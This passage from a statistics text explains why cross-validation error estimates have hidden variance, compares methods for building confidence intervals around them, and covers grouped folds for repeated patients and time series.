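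Bates and colleagues give an example with 90 cases and 1,000 inputs, only four of which affect a yes-or-no outcome. Even the best possible rule would be wrong 20% of the time. They fitted logistic regression with a lasso penalty and ran ten-fold cross-validation on 1,000 simulated datasets. The naive 90% intervals missed the true error rate 31% of the time instead of 10%.

The estimated variance was too small by a factor of 2.65, so the intervals needed to be about $\sqrt{2.65}\approx1.6$ times as wide. An interval meant to extend 1.645 standard errors on each side extended only about one, and a Gaussian variable falls at least that far from its mean about 31% of the time. An average correlation of about 0.018 between pairs of losses is enough to make the variance estimate this much too small.

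The problem does not always fade in larger samples. Bengio and Grandvalet simulated ten-fold cross-validation of least squares with 30 inputs. With well-behaved data, the covariance between folds contributed much of the variance in small samples and little in large ones. When they drew 5% of the cases from a distribution with 100 times the variance, the covariance contributed about as much as $v$ did, even with 20 training cases per coefficient.

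### Why one run cannot reveal the missing variance

Bengio and Grandvalet prove that no formula can remove this bias for every data distribution by estimating the two covariances from the held-out losses and adding them in.

Their proof starts with any estimator that can be written as a power series in the losses. Its expected value has to equal the variance formula above, whatever the distribution. That formula contains only variances and covariances, with no constant and no third or higher moments, so only the products $e_ie_j$ can be of use. Let $\mu$ be the expected held-out loss. The expected value of $e_i^2$ is $v+\mu^2$, and the expected value of a product of two different losses is $c_{\text{same}}+\mu^2$ or $c_{\text{diff}}+\mu^2$. If the estimator gives these three types of product total weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, its expected value is

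$$w_1(v+\mu^2)+w_2(c_{\text{same}}+\mu^2)+w_3(c_{\text{diff}}+\mu^2).$$

To match the variance formula, the weights must be $1/n$, $(m-1)/n$ and $(n-m)/n$. These add up to 1, so the estimator's expected value is the variance plus $\mu^2$. Removing $\mu^2$ would require weights that add up to 0, so no weights can meet both conditions. For example, the square of the cross-validation estimate has weights that match the formula, and its expected value is the variance plus $\mu^2$.

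Suppose chance raises all the losses in a run by 0.1. The differences between the losses don't change, so we can't tell from the data whether the run was unlucky or the problem is harder by 0.1.

Bengio and Grandvalet make this precise by splitting the losses into uncorrelated parts. With 100 cases and ten folds, there are 90 independent comparisons within folds, nine between fold averages, and one overall average. The comparisons within folds are enough to estimate $v-c_{\text{same}}$, and those between fold averages are enough to estimate $v+(m-1)c_{\text{same}}-m\,c_{\text{diff}}$. The analyst wants the variance of the overall average, but one run gives only one value of that average.

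Leave-one-out and two-fold cross-validation also lack an unbiased estimate of the variance. Leave-one-out has no pairs within a fold, but the remaining weights, $1/n$ and $(n-1)/n$, still add up to 1. In two-fold cross-validation, the two training sets have no cases in common, but each half trains the model that predicts the other half, so the covariance between the halves' errors is not known to be zero. If the analyst had several separate training sets, each with its own test set, the covariance between sets would be known to be zero and an unbiased estimate would exist.

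Repeating cross-validation with new folds does not help either, because it adds no new cases.

The theorem rules out only a universal unbiased formula based on the losses from one run. An estimate with a small bias could still be useful, and corrected intervals use additional model fits or assumptions about the procedure.

### Ten coin flips

In some problems, the dependence produces most of the error in the estimate. A simple example is a classifier that ignores its inputs and predicts whichever label is more common in its training set, with ties going to 0. If the labels are fair coin flips, each prediction is right half the time, so the model's risk is 0.5 whatever data it was trained on. The risk of the model therefore equals the risk of the procedure, and training on a smaller set does not increase it.

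A model that always predicts the majority label in its training data gets every leave-one-out prediction wrong on a dataset of five 0s and five 1s. Leaving out a 1 leaves four 1s and five 0s, so the model predicts 0, and leaving out a 0 makes it predict 1. The estimated error rate is 100%, and the naive standard error is zero because all ten losses are equal.

Ties are common. Ten fair coin flips split evenly with probability $252/1024=0.246$. When they do not, every training set has the same majority as the full sample, and leave-one-out gives exactly the training error. With six 1s and four 0s, for instance, both are 40%. The training error has a mean squared error of 0.025 here, the same as an error rate from ten independent test cases. A tie adds nothing to that figure, since the training error is then 50%, which is correct. Leave-one-out is off by 0.5 at a tie, so its mean squared error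 is

$$0.025+0.246\times0.5^2\approx0.087.$$

In this problem leave-one-out does more than three times worse than the training error it is supposed to improve on.

The three-number formula gives the same figure and shows where the dependence comes from. Pick any two of the ten cases. With probability $70/256=0.273$, the other eight labels split four to four, and each case's label then decides the model's prediction for the other. Both predictions are right if the two labels agree and wrong if they differ, so the two losses are equal. Otherwise, neither label can change the vote, and the losses are independent. A single loss has variance 0.25, so their covariance is $c_{\text{diff}}=0.273\times0.25=0.068$, and the variance of the estimate is $0.025+0.9\times0.068\approx0.087$.

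Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2026), in *Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority*, derive the covariance for any number of folds. It is again a quarter of the probability that two cases in different folds each have the deciding vote in the model that predicts the other. Let $U$ be the number of 1s among the $n-2m$ cases outside both folds, and $W$ the number among the other $m-1$ cases in one of the folds. Then

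$$c_{\text{diff}}=\frac14\sum_{u}P(U=u)\,P(W=t-u)^2,$$

where $t$ is $(n-m)/2$ rounded down.

For ten labels this gives a mean squared error of 0.043 with two folds and 0.052 with five. When the folds are large, the covariance is approximately

$$c_{\text{diff}}\approx\frac{k}{2\pi n\sqrt{2k-3}},$$

which grows like $\sqrt k/n$. Two folds are best in large samples, and even then the mean squared error is $1+2/\pi\approx1.64$ times that of $n$ independent test cases.

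Nachum and colleagues use the simple majority rule to prove the lower bound from the previous section, which covers every procedure that minimises the training error rate. Such a procedure picks the best-scoring rule from some collection. If the collection contains two different rules, they disagree at some input $x_0$. Suppose every case has the input $x_0$ and a fair coin decides its label. The procedure must then pick a rule that predicts the more common label at $x_0$, so it behaves exactly like the majority classifier, apart from how it breaks ties. The bound of order $\sqrt k/n$ therefore applies to it too.

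The example also undermines an intuitive argument for using many folds, which is that removing fewer cases disturbs the model less. Removing a typical fold changes the majority with a probability of order $1/\sqrt k$, so the prediction is most stable under leave-one-out, where the estimate is worst. Error bounds based on this type of stability therefore rank the numbers of folds in reverse order. Under leave-one-out, the model rarely changes its prediction, but when it does, the change depends on the label used to test it.

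### When the number of folds hardly matters

O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They show that for many procedures the variance is nearly the same for every $k$, and that leave-one-out often has the smallest variance.

Each case is used both for testing and for training. Let $a(z)$ be the expected loss on case $z$ when it is held out, averaged over possible training sets. Let $b(z)$ be the change in the model's expected risk when one training case is known to be $z$, multiplied by the size of the training set. An outlier, for example, may have a high $a$ because it is hard to predict and a high $b$ because it damages the fit.

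In $k$-fold cross-validation, every case is tested once and helps to train $k-1$ of the $k$ models. Its share of the testing and its share of the training are both $1/n$, whatever $k$ is. O'Connell and Speiser prove that

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CV}}_k-R_{n-m}(A)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[a(Z_i)-R_{n-m}(A)+b(Z_i)\big]+\text{remainder},$$

where $Z_i$ is the $i$-th case and the remainder contains all effects that depend jointly on two or more cases. The remainder is uncorrelated with the sum, so

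$$\operatorname{Var}(\widehat{\mathrm{CV}}_k)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(a)+\operatorname{Var}(b)+2\operatorname{Cov}(a,b)}{n}+\operatorname{Var}(\text{remainder}).$$

This is exact at every sample size. If the remainder's variance shrinks faster than $1/n$, the first term dominates. If $a$ and $b$ also converge to the same limits as the training sets grow, that term is the same for every $k$.

Textbook explanations often say that more folds raise the variance because the training sets overlap more. O'Connell and Speiser call this misleading. Their results give approximate values for Bengio and Grandvalet's covariances:

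$$c_{\text{same}}\approx\frac{k}{k-1}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}(b)}{n},\qquad c_{\text{diff}}\approx\frac{k(k-2)}{(k-1)^2}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}(b)}{n}+\frac{2k}{k-1}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(a,b)}{n}.$$

As overlap increases, the first part of $c_{\text{diff}}$ rises, but $c_{\text{same}}$ and the coefficient on $\operatorname{Cov}(a,b)$ fall. With the weights from the variance formula, roughly $1/k$ and $1-1/k$, the terms add up to $[\operatorname{Var}(b)+2\operatorname{Cov}(a,b)]/n$ for every $k$.

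The naive standard error leaves out that same sum, since it captures only $\operatorname{Var}(a)/n$. O'Connell and Speiser simulated a method that predicts a yes-or-no outcome by averaging the outcomes of nearby cases, and scored its predicted probabilities by squared error. The omitted part made up 45% of the leading variance.

In some problems $b$ is negligible. If a procedure chooses its model by minimising the same smooth loss that the analyst reports, then a small change to the model near the minimum barely alters its risk, and $b$ tends to zero. Logistic regression fitted by maximum likelihood and scored by log-loss is an example. The same reasoning explains why the covariance shrank in Bengio and Grandvalet's large, well-behaved samples. It gives little reassurance with 90 cases and 1,000 inputs, where the fitted model may be far from its limit.

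Changing the number of folds changes the smaller terms of the variance. O'Connell and Speiser divide the total variance into *sampling variance*, which comes from the cases the analyst happened to collect, and *split noise*, which comes from how those cases are split into folds. Averaging over $R$ repeats divides the split noise by $R$ but does not change the sampling variance, so the spread between repeats is almost no guide to the uncertainty due to the sample. Leave-one-out has no split noise, because there is only one way to split the cases. It therefore has the smallest variance of any $k$-fold scheme, up to still smaller terms, provided that the leading variance does not increase with the size of the training sets. O'Connell and Speiser construct exceptions to this condition but regard them as unusual.

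The procedure that predicts the average of the training outcomes shows how small the differences can be. For Gaussian outcomes with variance 1 and squared-error loss, the variance of the estimate is exactly

$$\frac{2}{n^2}\left(n-k+\frac{k^4}{(k-1)^3}\right).$$

The next table sets it beside the majority classifier, with 100 cases in both problems:

| Folds | Variance when predicting the average outcome | Variance when predicting the majority of fair coin flips |
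|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0228 | 0.0041 |
| 5 | 0.0210 | 0.0049 |
| 10 | 0.0207 | 0.0061 |
| 100 (leave-one-out) | 0.0206 | 0.0224 |

Leave-one-out is narrowly the best choice in the first problem but by far the worst in the second, where its variance is nine times that of an error rate from 100 independent test cases.

### Why the two results are compatible

Neither paper cites the other, but the coin flips fit into O'Connell and Speiser's formula. Over many training sets, the majority classifier predicts each label half the time, so the expected held-out loss $a$ is 0.5 whether the label is 0 or 1. Its risk is always 0.5, so no training case can change it and $b$ is zero. With an even number of training cases, the rule for ties changes this slightly, but the effect is negligible in large samples. The leading term therefore vanishes, and all the variance is in the remainder. The formula still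 holds, but the conclusion that $k$ hardly matters does not, because it requires the remainder to be small compared with $1/n$.

This result depends heavily on the coin being fair. With a fair coin and 1,000 labels, leave-one-out has 26 times the mean squared error of independent test cases. If 60% of the labels are 1s, its mean squared error on 100 labels is 0.0039, compared with 0.0024 for independent test cases, and with 1,000 labels the difference disappears because a tie is so unlikely. Nachum and colleagues' bound is for the worst case, so it allows the most damaging distribution at each sample size. O'Connell and Speiser's result describes one distribution as the sample grows, under conditions that exclude this type of near-tie.

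Real problems can still come close to the worst case. A researcher may test whether some measurements predict a disease, using equal numbers of patients and healthy controls, when the measurements carry no information. The classifier can then learn little from the data except the label counts. With exactly equal groups, the majority classifier always has a leave-one-out error of 100%, although the draws are no longer independent if the study fixes the group sizes.

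The remainder can also matter without a near-tie. O'Connell and Speiser prove this for one-nearest-neighbour regression, which predicts the outcome of the single most similar training case. Its held-out error contains the noise in the test case minus the noise in that training case. The squared error therefore includes a product of the two noises, which is a joint effect of two cases. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, these products contribute at least $4\sigma^4/n$ to the variance of the estimate at every sample size. For such a method, the variance of the estimate can depend on $k$.

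### Choosing the number of folds

No value of $k$ is best for every procedure. In their 2025 paper, Nachum and colleagues contrast the majority classifier with a procedure that learns linear functions. The linear procedure needs as many folds as possible because the risk of its models changes sharply when it loses training cases. The paper also shows that for any $k$ there is a procedure for which cross-validation is no more accurate, up to a constant factor, than testing on a single fold. In Bengio and Grandvalet's simulations with 120 cases, the variance was sometimes smallest with leave-one-out and sometimes with an intermediate number of folds.

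When a procedure's predictions change smoothly with the data and the loss averages over cases, using more folds reduces the upward bias from smaller training sets and usually does not increase the variance. Computing time is therefore the main reason to stop at five or ten. Under a further condition on the joint effects, which holds when predicting an average, O'Connell and Speiser show that one run with many folds is better than repeated runs with few folds for the same number of model fits. In their simulations with 250 cases, the variance for squared error fell steadily from two folds to five, ten and leave-one-out.

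Error rates need more caution when the signal is weak, because a few labels may determine what the model predicts. Leave-one-out is a poor choice in this case. An estimated error rate well above 50% on two balanced classes is a warning sign, because it may have the same cause as the ten wrong predictions at a tie.

The uncertainty also depends on the loss. A common score for medical classifiers is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Ordinary $k$-fold cross-validation compares only patients in the same fold, because their scores come from the same model, so ten folds use a tenth of the possible pairs. In O'Connell and Speiser's simulations, five folds had a lower variance than ten at every sample size. Holding out every combination of a fold of patients with the disease and a fold of patients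 without it covers all the pairs, but takes $k^2$ fits.

Five or ten folds are a reasonable default when the analyst does not know which situation applies. In the table above, ten folds have less than 1% more variance than leave-one-out when predicting an average, and about a quarter of its variance when predicting coin flips. Five folds have slightly more variance than ten in the first problem and slightly less in the second. Changing the number of folds does not fix the naive interval, because in well-behaved problems the variance that the interval omits is, to leading order, the same for every $k$.

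## Confidence intervals that allow for the dependence

The naive interval is too narrow because it treats dependent losses as independent. Some statisticians refit the model many more times to measure the missing uncertainty directly. Others have worked out when the naive interval is correct, and for which quantity. Depending on the method, the interval may be for the risk of the final model, the procedure risk, or the average risk of the $k$ models fitted during cross-validation.

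All three quantities are averages over new cases. In the earlier example with two types of patient, even a perfect interval for the model risk would not show that the expected loss was five times as high for one type as for the other.

### Nested cross-validation

Bates and colleagues run cross-validation on part of the data and compare the resulting error estimate with the error on the rest. They call this *nested cross-validation*, which is also the name of a different method, used for choosing settings.

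Suppose the analyst sets some cases aside. Cross-validation on the remaining cases gives an estimate $\hat E$. A model $\tilde f$ fitted to all the remaining cases has risk $R(\tilde f)$, and its average loss on the cases set aside is $\bar e_{\text{out}}$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat E-R(\tilde f))^2\big]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat E-\bar e_{\text{out}})^2\big]}_{(a)}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar e_{\text{out}}-R(\tilde f))^2\big]}_{(b)}.$$

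The left-hand side is the mean squared error of cross-validation, which the analyst cannot observe because $R(\tilde f)$ is unknown. But the analyst can estimate both terms on the right. Term (a) is the expected squared difference between two known numbers. Term (b) is the sampling variance of an average of independent losses, so its usual estimate is the sample variance of the losses divided by their number.

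The identity follows from writing $\hat E-\bar e_{\text{out}}$ as $(\hat E-R(\tilde f))-(\bar e_{\text{out}}-R(\tilde f))$ and squaring it. The cross term averages to zero because, once the remaining cases are fixed, $\bar e_{\text{out}}$ equals $R(\tilde f)$ on average.

The full algorithm has an outer and an inner loop:

1. Divide the cases at random into $k$ folds and set one aside.
2. Run $(k-1)$-fold cross-validation on the other folds and average the losses. This is the inner loop.
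3. Fit one model to all the other folds and average its losses on the fold set aside.
4. Record the squared difference between the two averages as (a). Record the sample variance of the losses in the fold set aside, divided by the number of cases in it, as (b).
5. Do the same for every other fold, then start again with new random folds. Bates and colleagues use 200 divisions.
6. Subtract the average of (b) from the average of (a).

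The result is an unbiased estimate of the mean squared error for a dataset one fold smaller than the real one. This doesn't contradict Bengio and Grandvalet's theorem, which concerns a single run of cross-validation. To adjust for the smaller dataset, Bates and colleagues multiply the estimate by $(k-1)/k$. They also keep its square root between the naive standard error and $\sqrt k$ times the naive standard error. The upper limit is the standard error that $n/k$ independent losses would give.

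The centre of the interval needs a correction too, because the inner models train on two folds fewer than the final model. Ordinary cross-validation trains on one fold fewer, so the difference between the nested average $\hat E_{\text{nested}}$ and the ordinary estimate shows how much one extra fold helps. If the excess error shrinks like $1/n$, the last fold helps $(k-2)/k$ times as much as the one before it. The total correction is therefore

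$$\widehat{\text{bias}}=\Big(1+\frac{k-2}{k}\Big)\big(\hat E_{\text{nested}}-\widehat{\mathrm{CV}}_k\big),$$

and the 90% interval is

$$\hat E_{\text{nested}}-\widehat{\text{bias}}\;\pm\;1.645\sqrt{\widehat{\text{MSE}}}.$$

For least squares with 100 cases, 20 inputs and ten folds, the two estimates average 1.339 and 1.290. The correction moves the centre of the interval to 1.251 on average, close to the procedure's true risk of 1.253.

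One division of the six points from the earlier example gives these numbers:

| Fold set aside | Inner cross-validation estimate | Average loss on the fold | (a) | (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.11 | 0.55 | 2.45 | 0.21 |
| B | 1.44 | 1.25 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| C | 1.78 | 0.68 | 1.21 | 0.10 |

The last two columns average 1.23 and 0.44. Their difference is 0.80, and two-thirds of that is 0.53, whose square root is 0.73. This exceeds the ceiling of $\sqrt3\times0.33\approx0.56$, so we use the ceiling as the standard error. After the bias correction the interval is $0.51\pm0.93$, while the naive interval is $0.83\pm0.54$. Six points are far too few for a Gaussian interval, which is why the lower end of the corrected interval is negative, an impossible value for a squared error. The values of (a) also vary widely within one division, so the method needs many divisions.

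The interval is for the risk of the final model, even though the cross-validation estimate is often closer to the procedure risk. Bates and colleagues chose this target because the identity applies to it and they knew of no equivalent for the procedure risk. In most settings in their tables, the intervals missed the two risks about equally often.

### Coverage and cost

Bates and colleagues do not prove that the interval has the right coverage, so the evidence comes from simulations. The next table shows how often 90% intervals missed the final model's risk in the previous section's example (logistic regression with a lasso penalty and 1,000 inputs) and in two variants of it. The hold-out interval comes from training on 80% of the cases and testing on the rest, after which the model is refitted on all the data.

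| Cases | Correlation of neighbouring inputs | Naive | Nested | Hold-out | Width of nested interval relative to naive | Width of hold-out interval relative to naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | 28% | 13% | 16% | 1.53 | 2.24 |
| 200 | 0 | 21% | 8% | 13% | 1.66 | 2.26 |
| 90 | 0.5 | 30% | 13% | 19% | 1.80 | 2.25 |

The first row is the original example, for which Bates and colleagues also report a naive miss rate of 31%. Nested intervals came much closer to the intended 10% in all three settings and were narrower than the hold-out intervals.

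The results on real data were less clear-cut. Bates and colleagues drew samples of 50 American communities, predicted crime rates from 99 characteristics, and used the remaining communities to find each model's true risk. The naive intervals missed the true risk 24% of the time, the nested ones 14% and the hold-out ones 34%. The nested intervals were 2.8 times as wide as the naive ones.

For least squares with 20 inputs, the naive interval had poor coverage until the sample reached about 400 cases. The nested interval worked at every sample size, though it was somewhat too wide in very small samples.

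The main drawback is the computing time. Each division into ten folds needs 55 fits, 45 that each leave out a pair of folds and ten that each leave out one. With 200 divisions this comes to 11,000 fits, compared with ten for ordinary cross-validation. The sparse logistic examples took 6 to 17 seconds on a personal computer, but a model that takes an hour to fit would need about 15 months.

Cao and Stringer (2026), in *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression*, obtain the nested interval from a single fit. Their method works for squared error when the predictions on the training cases are a linear function of the outcomes, $\hat y=Hy$, as in ridge regression and spline smoothing with a fixed penalty. If $B$ is any block of cases, the held-out errors after removing the whole block are

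$$y_B-\hat f^{(-B)}(x_B)=(I-H_{BB})^{-1}(y_B-\hat y_B),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_{BB}$ the part of $H$ that belongs to the block. With a single case in the block, this is the leverage formula for leave-one-out. For fold A of the six points, the residuals of the full line are $-0.05$ and $-0.79$, and the formula turns them into the held-out errors $-0.3$ and $-1.0$.

Applying the formula to every fold and every pair of folds gives all the losses that nested cross-validation needs. With five folds and 200 divisions, the formula replaces 3,000 fits. Each pair of folds requires inverting a matrix with $2n/k$ rows, so the method saves the most computation when there are many folds. It does not apply to the lasso or logistic regression, so it cannot speed up the sparse logistic examples above.

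### When the naive interval is correct

Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, keep the cheap interval and change the target. Let $\bar R$ be the average risk of the $k$ models fitted during cross-validation. For independent cases from one distribution, they prove that a sufficiently stable procedure satisfies

$$\frac{\sqrt n}{\sigma}\big(\widehat{\mathrm{CV}}_k-\bar R\big)\;\to\;N(0,1),\qquad \sigma^2=\operatorname{Var}(a(Z)),$$

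where $a(z)$ is again the expected loss on case $z$ when it is held out. The spread of the held-out losses gives a consistent estimate of $\sigma^2$, so the naive interval is correct for $\bar R$ in large samples. This target removes the variance that the naive interval omits. If an outlier makes the fitted models worse, it raises both the cross-validation estimate and $\bar R$, and the effect cancels in the difference.

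Replacing one training case can change both the model's loss on a new case and its risk. The *loss stability* $\gamma$ is the mean squared difference between these two changes, and the theorem's stability condition is that $n\gamma/\sigma^2$ goes to zero.

A procedure that predicts the average outcome meets the condition easily, because replacing one of $n$ outcomes moves the prediction by an amount of order $1/n$, which makes $\gamma$ of order $1/n^2$. The majority classifier with fair coin flips does not meet it, because replacing one label reverses the prediction with probability of order $1/\sqrt n$, so $\gamma$ shrinks far too slowly, and $\sigma^2$ is essentially zero.

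Bayle and colleagues tested the interval on a particle-physics dataset and a dataset of flight delays, with samples of 700 to 11,000 cases. They used penalised linear and logistic regression, neural networks and random forests, all made deliberately stable with strong penalties or shallow trees. Their 95% intervals had coverage close to 95% and were narrower than the alternatives.

The theorem is less useful in small samples. Bates and colleagues point out that procedures may not be stable when there are few cases or many inputs, and that it is unclear how the large-sample theory relates to the poor coverage in their sparse logistic example. Also, few analysts care about the average risk of models they will discard.

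### Intervals for the procedure risk

Morgane Austern and Wenda Zhou proved a central limit theorem for the procedure risk at the training size of the folds. Its variance must also include the effect of each case on the fitted models. In Lei's simplified proof, this variance is $\operatorname{Var}(a+b)$, where $b$ is the training effect from the previous section.

This target requires stronger conditions. According to Bayle and colleagues, Austern and Zhou require the loss itself to be stable, not just the loss minus the model's risk. They also require *second-order stability*, meaning that the effect of replacing one training case hardly depends on whether another case has changed too. Lei weakens this second condition so that it applies only to the model's risk.

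The two targets coincide when the fitted models all have nearly the same risk. Lei's condition for this is that $n$ times the typical change in model risk from replacing one training case is small compared with $\sigma$. The naive interval then covers the procedure risk as well. Predicting the average outcome meets this condition too. Replacing one training case changes the loss on a new case by order $1/n$, but changes the model's risk only by order $1/n^{1.5}$, because the prediction is already close to the best one.

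When the targets differ, the analyst has to estimate $\operatorname{Var}(a+b)$. Lei writes that it is unclear how to do this consistently from the $n$ cases alone, but a few extra cases are enough. The analyst swaps one of the original cases for an extra one, reruns cross-validation, and records the change $\Delta_i$ in the estimate. After $m$ such swaps, each starting from the original data, the estimated variance is

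$$\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(n\Delta_i)^2.$$

Lei suggests setting aside about $\sqrt n$ cases for this purpose. With 10,000 cases that means about 100 more runs of cross-validation.

For their own estimate, Austern and Zhou run cross-validation on half the data, then repeat it with each case from the other half swapped in, one at a time. With 500 cases and five folds, this takes 1,255 fits. When Bates and colleagues tried it on least squares with 200 cases and 20 inputs, the intervals were about twice as wide as those from nested cross-validation. Part of the reason was a mistake in the formula. Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error* that the standard error should be smaller by a factor of $\sqrt2$.

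### Cheaper corrections and the bootstrap

Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio proposed a correction that needs almost no extra computing. It applies to Monte Carlo cross-validation with $K$ random splits, each with $n_{\text{test}}$ held-out cases. If $s^2$ is the sample variance of the $K$ average errors, the corrected squared standard error is

$$\Big(\frac1K+\frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n-n_{\text{test}}}\Big)s^2.$$

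Without the second term, the analyst could make the interval as narrow as desired by drawing more splits. If each split holds out a tenth of the data, the correction widens the interval by a factor of 1.45 with ten splits and 3.5 with 100.

The formula is exact if the errors from any two splits have a correlation equal to the fraction of the data held out. The true correlation depends on the procedure and the data, so the correction is a rule of thumb. Nadeau and Bengio also proposed a more cautious interval, the *conservative Z*. It divides the data at random into two halves, computes an error estimate from each, and takes half the squared difference between them. The average of this quantity over many random divisions is the variance estimate. The two halves share no cases, but each error estimate uses only half the data, so the method tends to overestimate the variance.

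Another approach is to bootstrap the whole procedure. The analyst draws many datasets of size $n$ from the original cases with replacement, recomputes the error estimate on each, and takes the interval from the percentiles of the results. Copies of one case could end up in both the training and the test data, which would make the error look too low. One version avoids this by leaving out all copies of a case together. With 500 cases and 100 bootstrap datasets, this version needs more than 30,000 fits.

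Bradley Efron and Robert Tibshirani's .632 bootstrap avoids the second layer of resampling. It combines the training error with the error on cases missing from each bootstrap sample, and derives a standard error from how strongly each case influences the result. Bates and colleagues found that its intervals generally had acceptable coverage, but its estimates were usually more biased than those from nested cross-validation. For the samples of 50 communities, the true squared error was 0.029. The nested estimate averaged the same, and the .632 estimate averaged 0.047.

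### The benchmark

Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues, who had proposed none of the methods, compared 13 types of interval on 19 sources of data, using more than 135 years of processor time. One source was a large physics dataset and the other 18 were simulated, seven of them by a language model fine-tuned on the rows of real tables. For each combination of source, sample size and learning procedure, they generally drew 500 datasets of up to 10,000 cases each and used another 100,000 cases to find the true risks.

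The first round used decision trees, random forests, and linear and logistic regression with and without a penalty. A 95% interval passed if its coverage fell short of 95% by no more than 10 percentage points on average and its median width was at most eight standard deviations of the estimate. An ideal interval would be about four standard deviations wide. The coverage threshold is lenient, since an interval with 86% coverage would pass.

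| Interval | Result |
|---|---|
| Nested cross-validation | Very accurate coverage with 100 and 500 cases, slightly wide |
| Conservative Z | Very accurate coverage with 100 and 500 cases, slightly wide |
| Naive interval, k-fold | Passed; much narrower than hold-out |
| Naive interval, leave-one-out | Dropped after noticeably worse coverage in small samples |
| Nadeau and Bengio's correction | Passed; much narrower than hold-out |
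| Hold-out with a tenth of the data | Reliable but wide |
| Five repeats of two-fold cross-validation | Dropped; coverage for random forests began near 90% and fell as samples grew |

Bias explains the last result. Two-fold cross-validation trains on half the data, and a random forest keeps improving with more data, so the estimated error rate is too high. As the sample grows, the interval narrows around this overestimate. For each type of interval, average coverage was similar for model risk and procedure risk, so the choice between these two targets mattered less than the choice of method.

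These results leave out three of the data sources, on which every method did very badly for squared error. These sources had extreme outliers, heavy-tailed outcomes or strongly correlated inputs. No interval method can correct for an average that depends on a few very large losses, but coverage improved considerably when Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues limited the influence of extreme errors on the loss.

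The benchmark supports nested cross-validation when there are a few hundred cases and the model is quick to fit. With thousands of cases, the naive $k$-fold interval and Nadeau and Bengio's correction are both sensible for most procedures. The naive interval is still risky when there are few cases per input, as in the sparse logistic examples.

### Comparing two models

Researchers often want an interval for the difference in error between two procedures. The natural approach is to subtract one loss from the other on each held-out case and compute the naive interval for the differences. Scoring both procedures on the same noisy outcomes cancels much of the noise and makes the interval narrower.

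Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2026), in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, show that this cancellation can make the interval invalid. They compare two lasso fits with slightly different penalties in a linear model with independent Gaussian inputs, where at least one input has no effect on the outcome. Each fit meets the stability condition, and the naive interval for its error has accurate coverage, but the interval for the difference between the two errors misses the true value far too often.

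The reason is easiest to see with *soft-thresholding*, a close relative of the lasso. It moves each least-squares coefficient towards zero by $\lambda/n$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty, and sets any coefficient smaller than that in absolute value to zero. Suppose the second fit uses a penalty of $\lambda+\delta$, with $\delta$ fixed and $\lambda$ of order $\sqrt n$. The two fitted values of a coefficient then differ by $\delta/n$ if both fits keep it, and are equal if both drop it.

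When the coefficient of an irrelevant input lies very close to the threshold, replacing one training case can change whether the fits keep that input. This happens with a probability of order $1/\sqrt n$ and changes the difference between the two fits by an amount of order $1/n$, so the loss stability $\gamma$ of the comparison is at least of order $1/n^{2.5}$. The variance $\sigma^2$ of the loss differences also shrinks, like $1/n^2$, because the two fits become nearly identical. The ratio $n\gamma/\sigma^2$ has to go to zero, but it grows at least as fast as $\sqrt n$. For a single fit, noise in the outcomes keeps $\sigma^2$ near a positive constant, and the ratio shrinks like $1/n$.

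More data therefore does not fix the problem, even in this simple setting. The theorem covers only soft-thresholding and the lasso, but earlier experiments by Bayle and colleagues suggest a similar problem with other methods. When they weakened the penalty on a neural network and let the trees of a random forest grow deeper, the intervals for each procedure's own error remained good. But when they compared the two procedures, every test except the hold-out test falsely detected an improvement more often than the intended 5% of the time. The hold-out test compares two fixed models on new cases, so instability in the fitting doesn't affect its validity, but the test has less power to detect a real difference.

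## When new cases differ from the folds or the score has been used to choose

A confidence interval around a cross-validation estimate helps only if cross-validation is estimating the right quantity. The held-out cases have to resemble the cases on which people will use the model, and the score must not have been used to choose that model. If either condition fails, collecting more data can narrow the interval around a wrong number.

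### Repeated patients and time series

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, imagine a program that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, two patients walk at 0.6 and 0.2, and each person supplies ten recordings. If the analyst assigns the 40 recordings to folds at random, almost every held-out recording has others from the same person in the training set. The program gets every diagnosis right because nobody else walks at that person's speed. If all ten recordings of a person go into the same fold, the program misdiagnoses the slow healthy person and the fast patient, and its accuracy drops to about 50%. Only the lower figure is relevant to a new patient, who has no earlier recordings in the data.

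Saeb and colleagues found the same effect in smartphone recordings of 30 volunteers. They used random forests to recognise six activities, such as sitting and climbing stairs. With random folds, the error rate was about 2%, even with two volunteers. When each volunteer's recordings were kept in the same fold, it was 27% with two volunteers and about 7% with thirty. They also simulated patients so that they could measure the true error on new people, and keeping each person's data in one fold gave a much closer estimate of it than random folds did. They reviewed studies that predicted clinical outcomes from phones and wearable sensors and found that almost half had used random folds.

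*Grouped folds* keep all records from one patient or one hospital in the same fold. Folds should be grouped by patient if the model is meant for new patients, and by hospital if it is meant for new hospitals. If the model will predict the future state of patients already in the data, the same patient may appear in both the training and test data, as long as the training records are earlier than the test records.

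Grouped folds can underestimate performance when there are few groups. *Whole blood gene expression within days after total-body irradiation predicts long term survival* used three samples from each of 24 minipigs. It reported results from both random and grouped folds, on the view that random folds overestimate performance and grouped folds underestimate it.

In a time series, random folds let the model train on data from after the days it is tested on. Suppose a quantity changes each day by an independent random step with variance 1. If the values for the days just before and after a held-out day are known, their average predicts it with a mean squared error of 0.5. A forecaster has only past values, and the latest one predicts the next day with a mean squared error of 1 and the value 30 days ahead with a mean squared error of 30.

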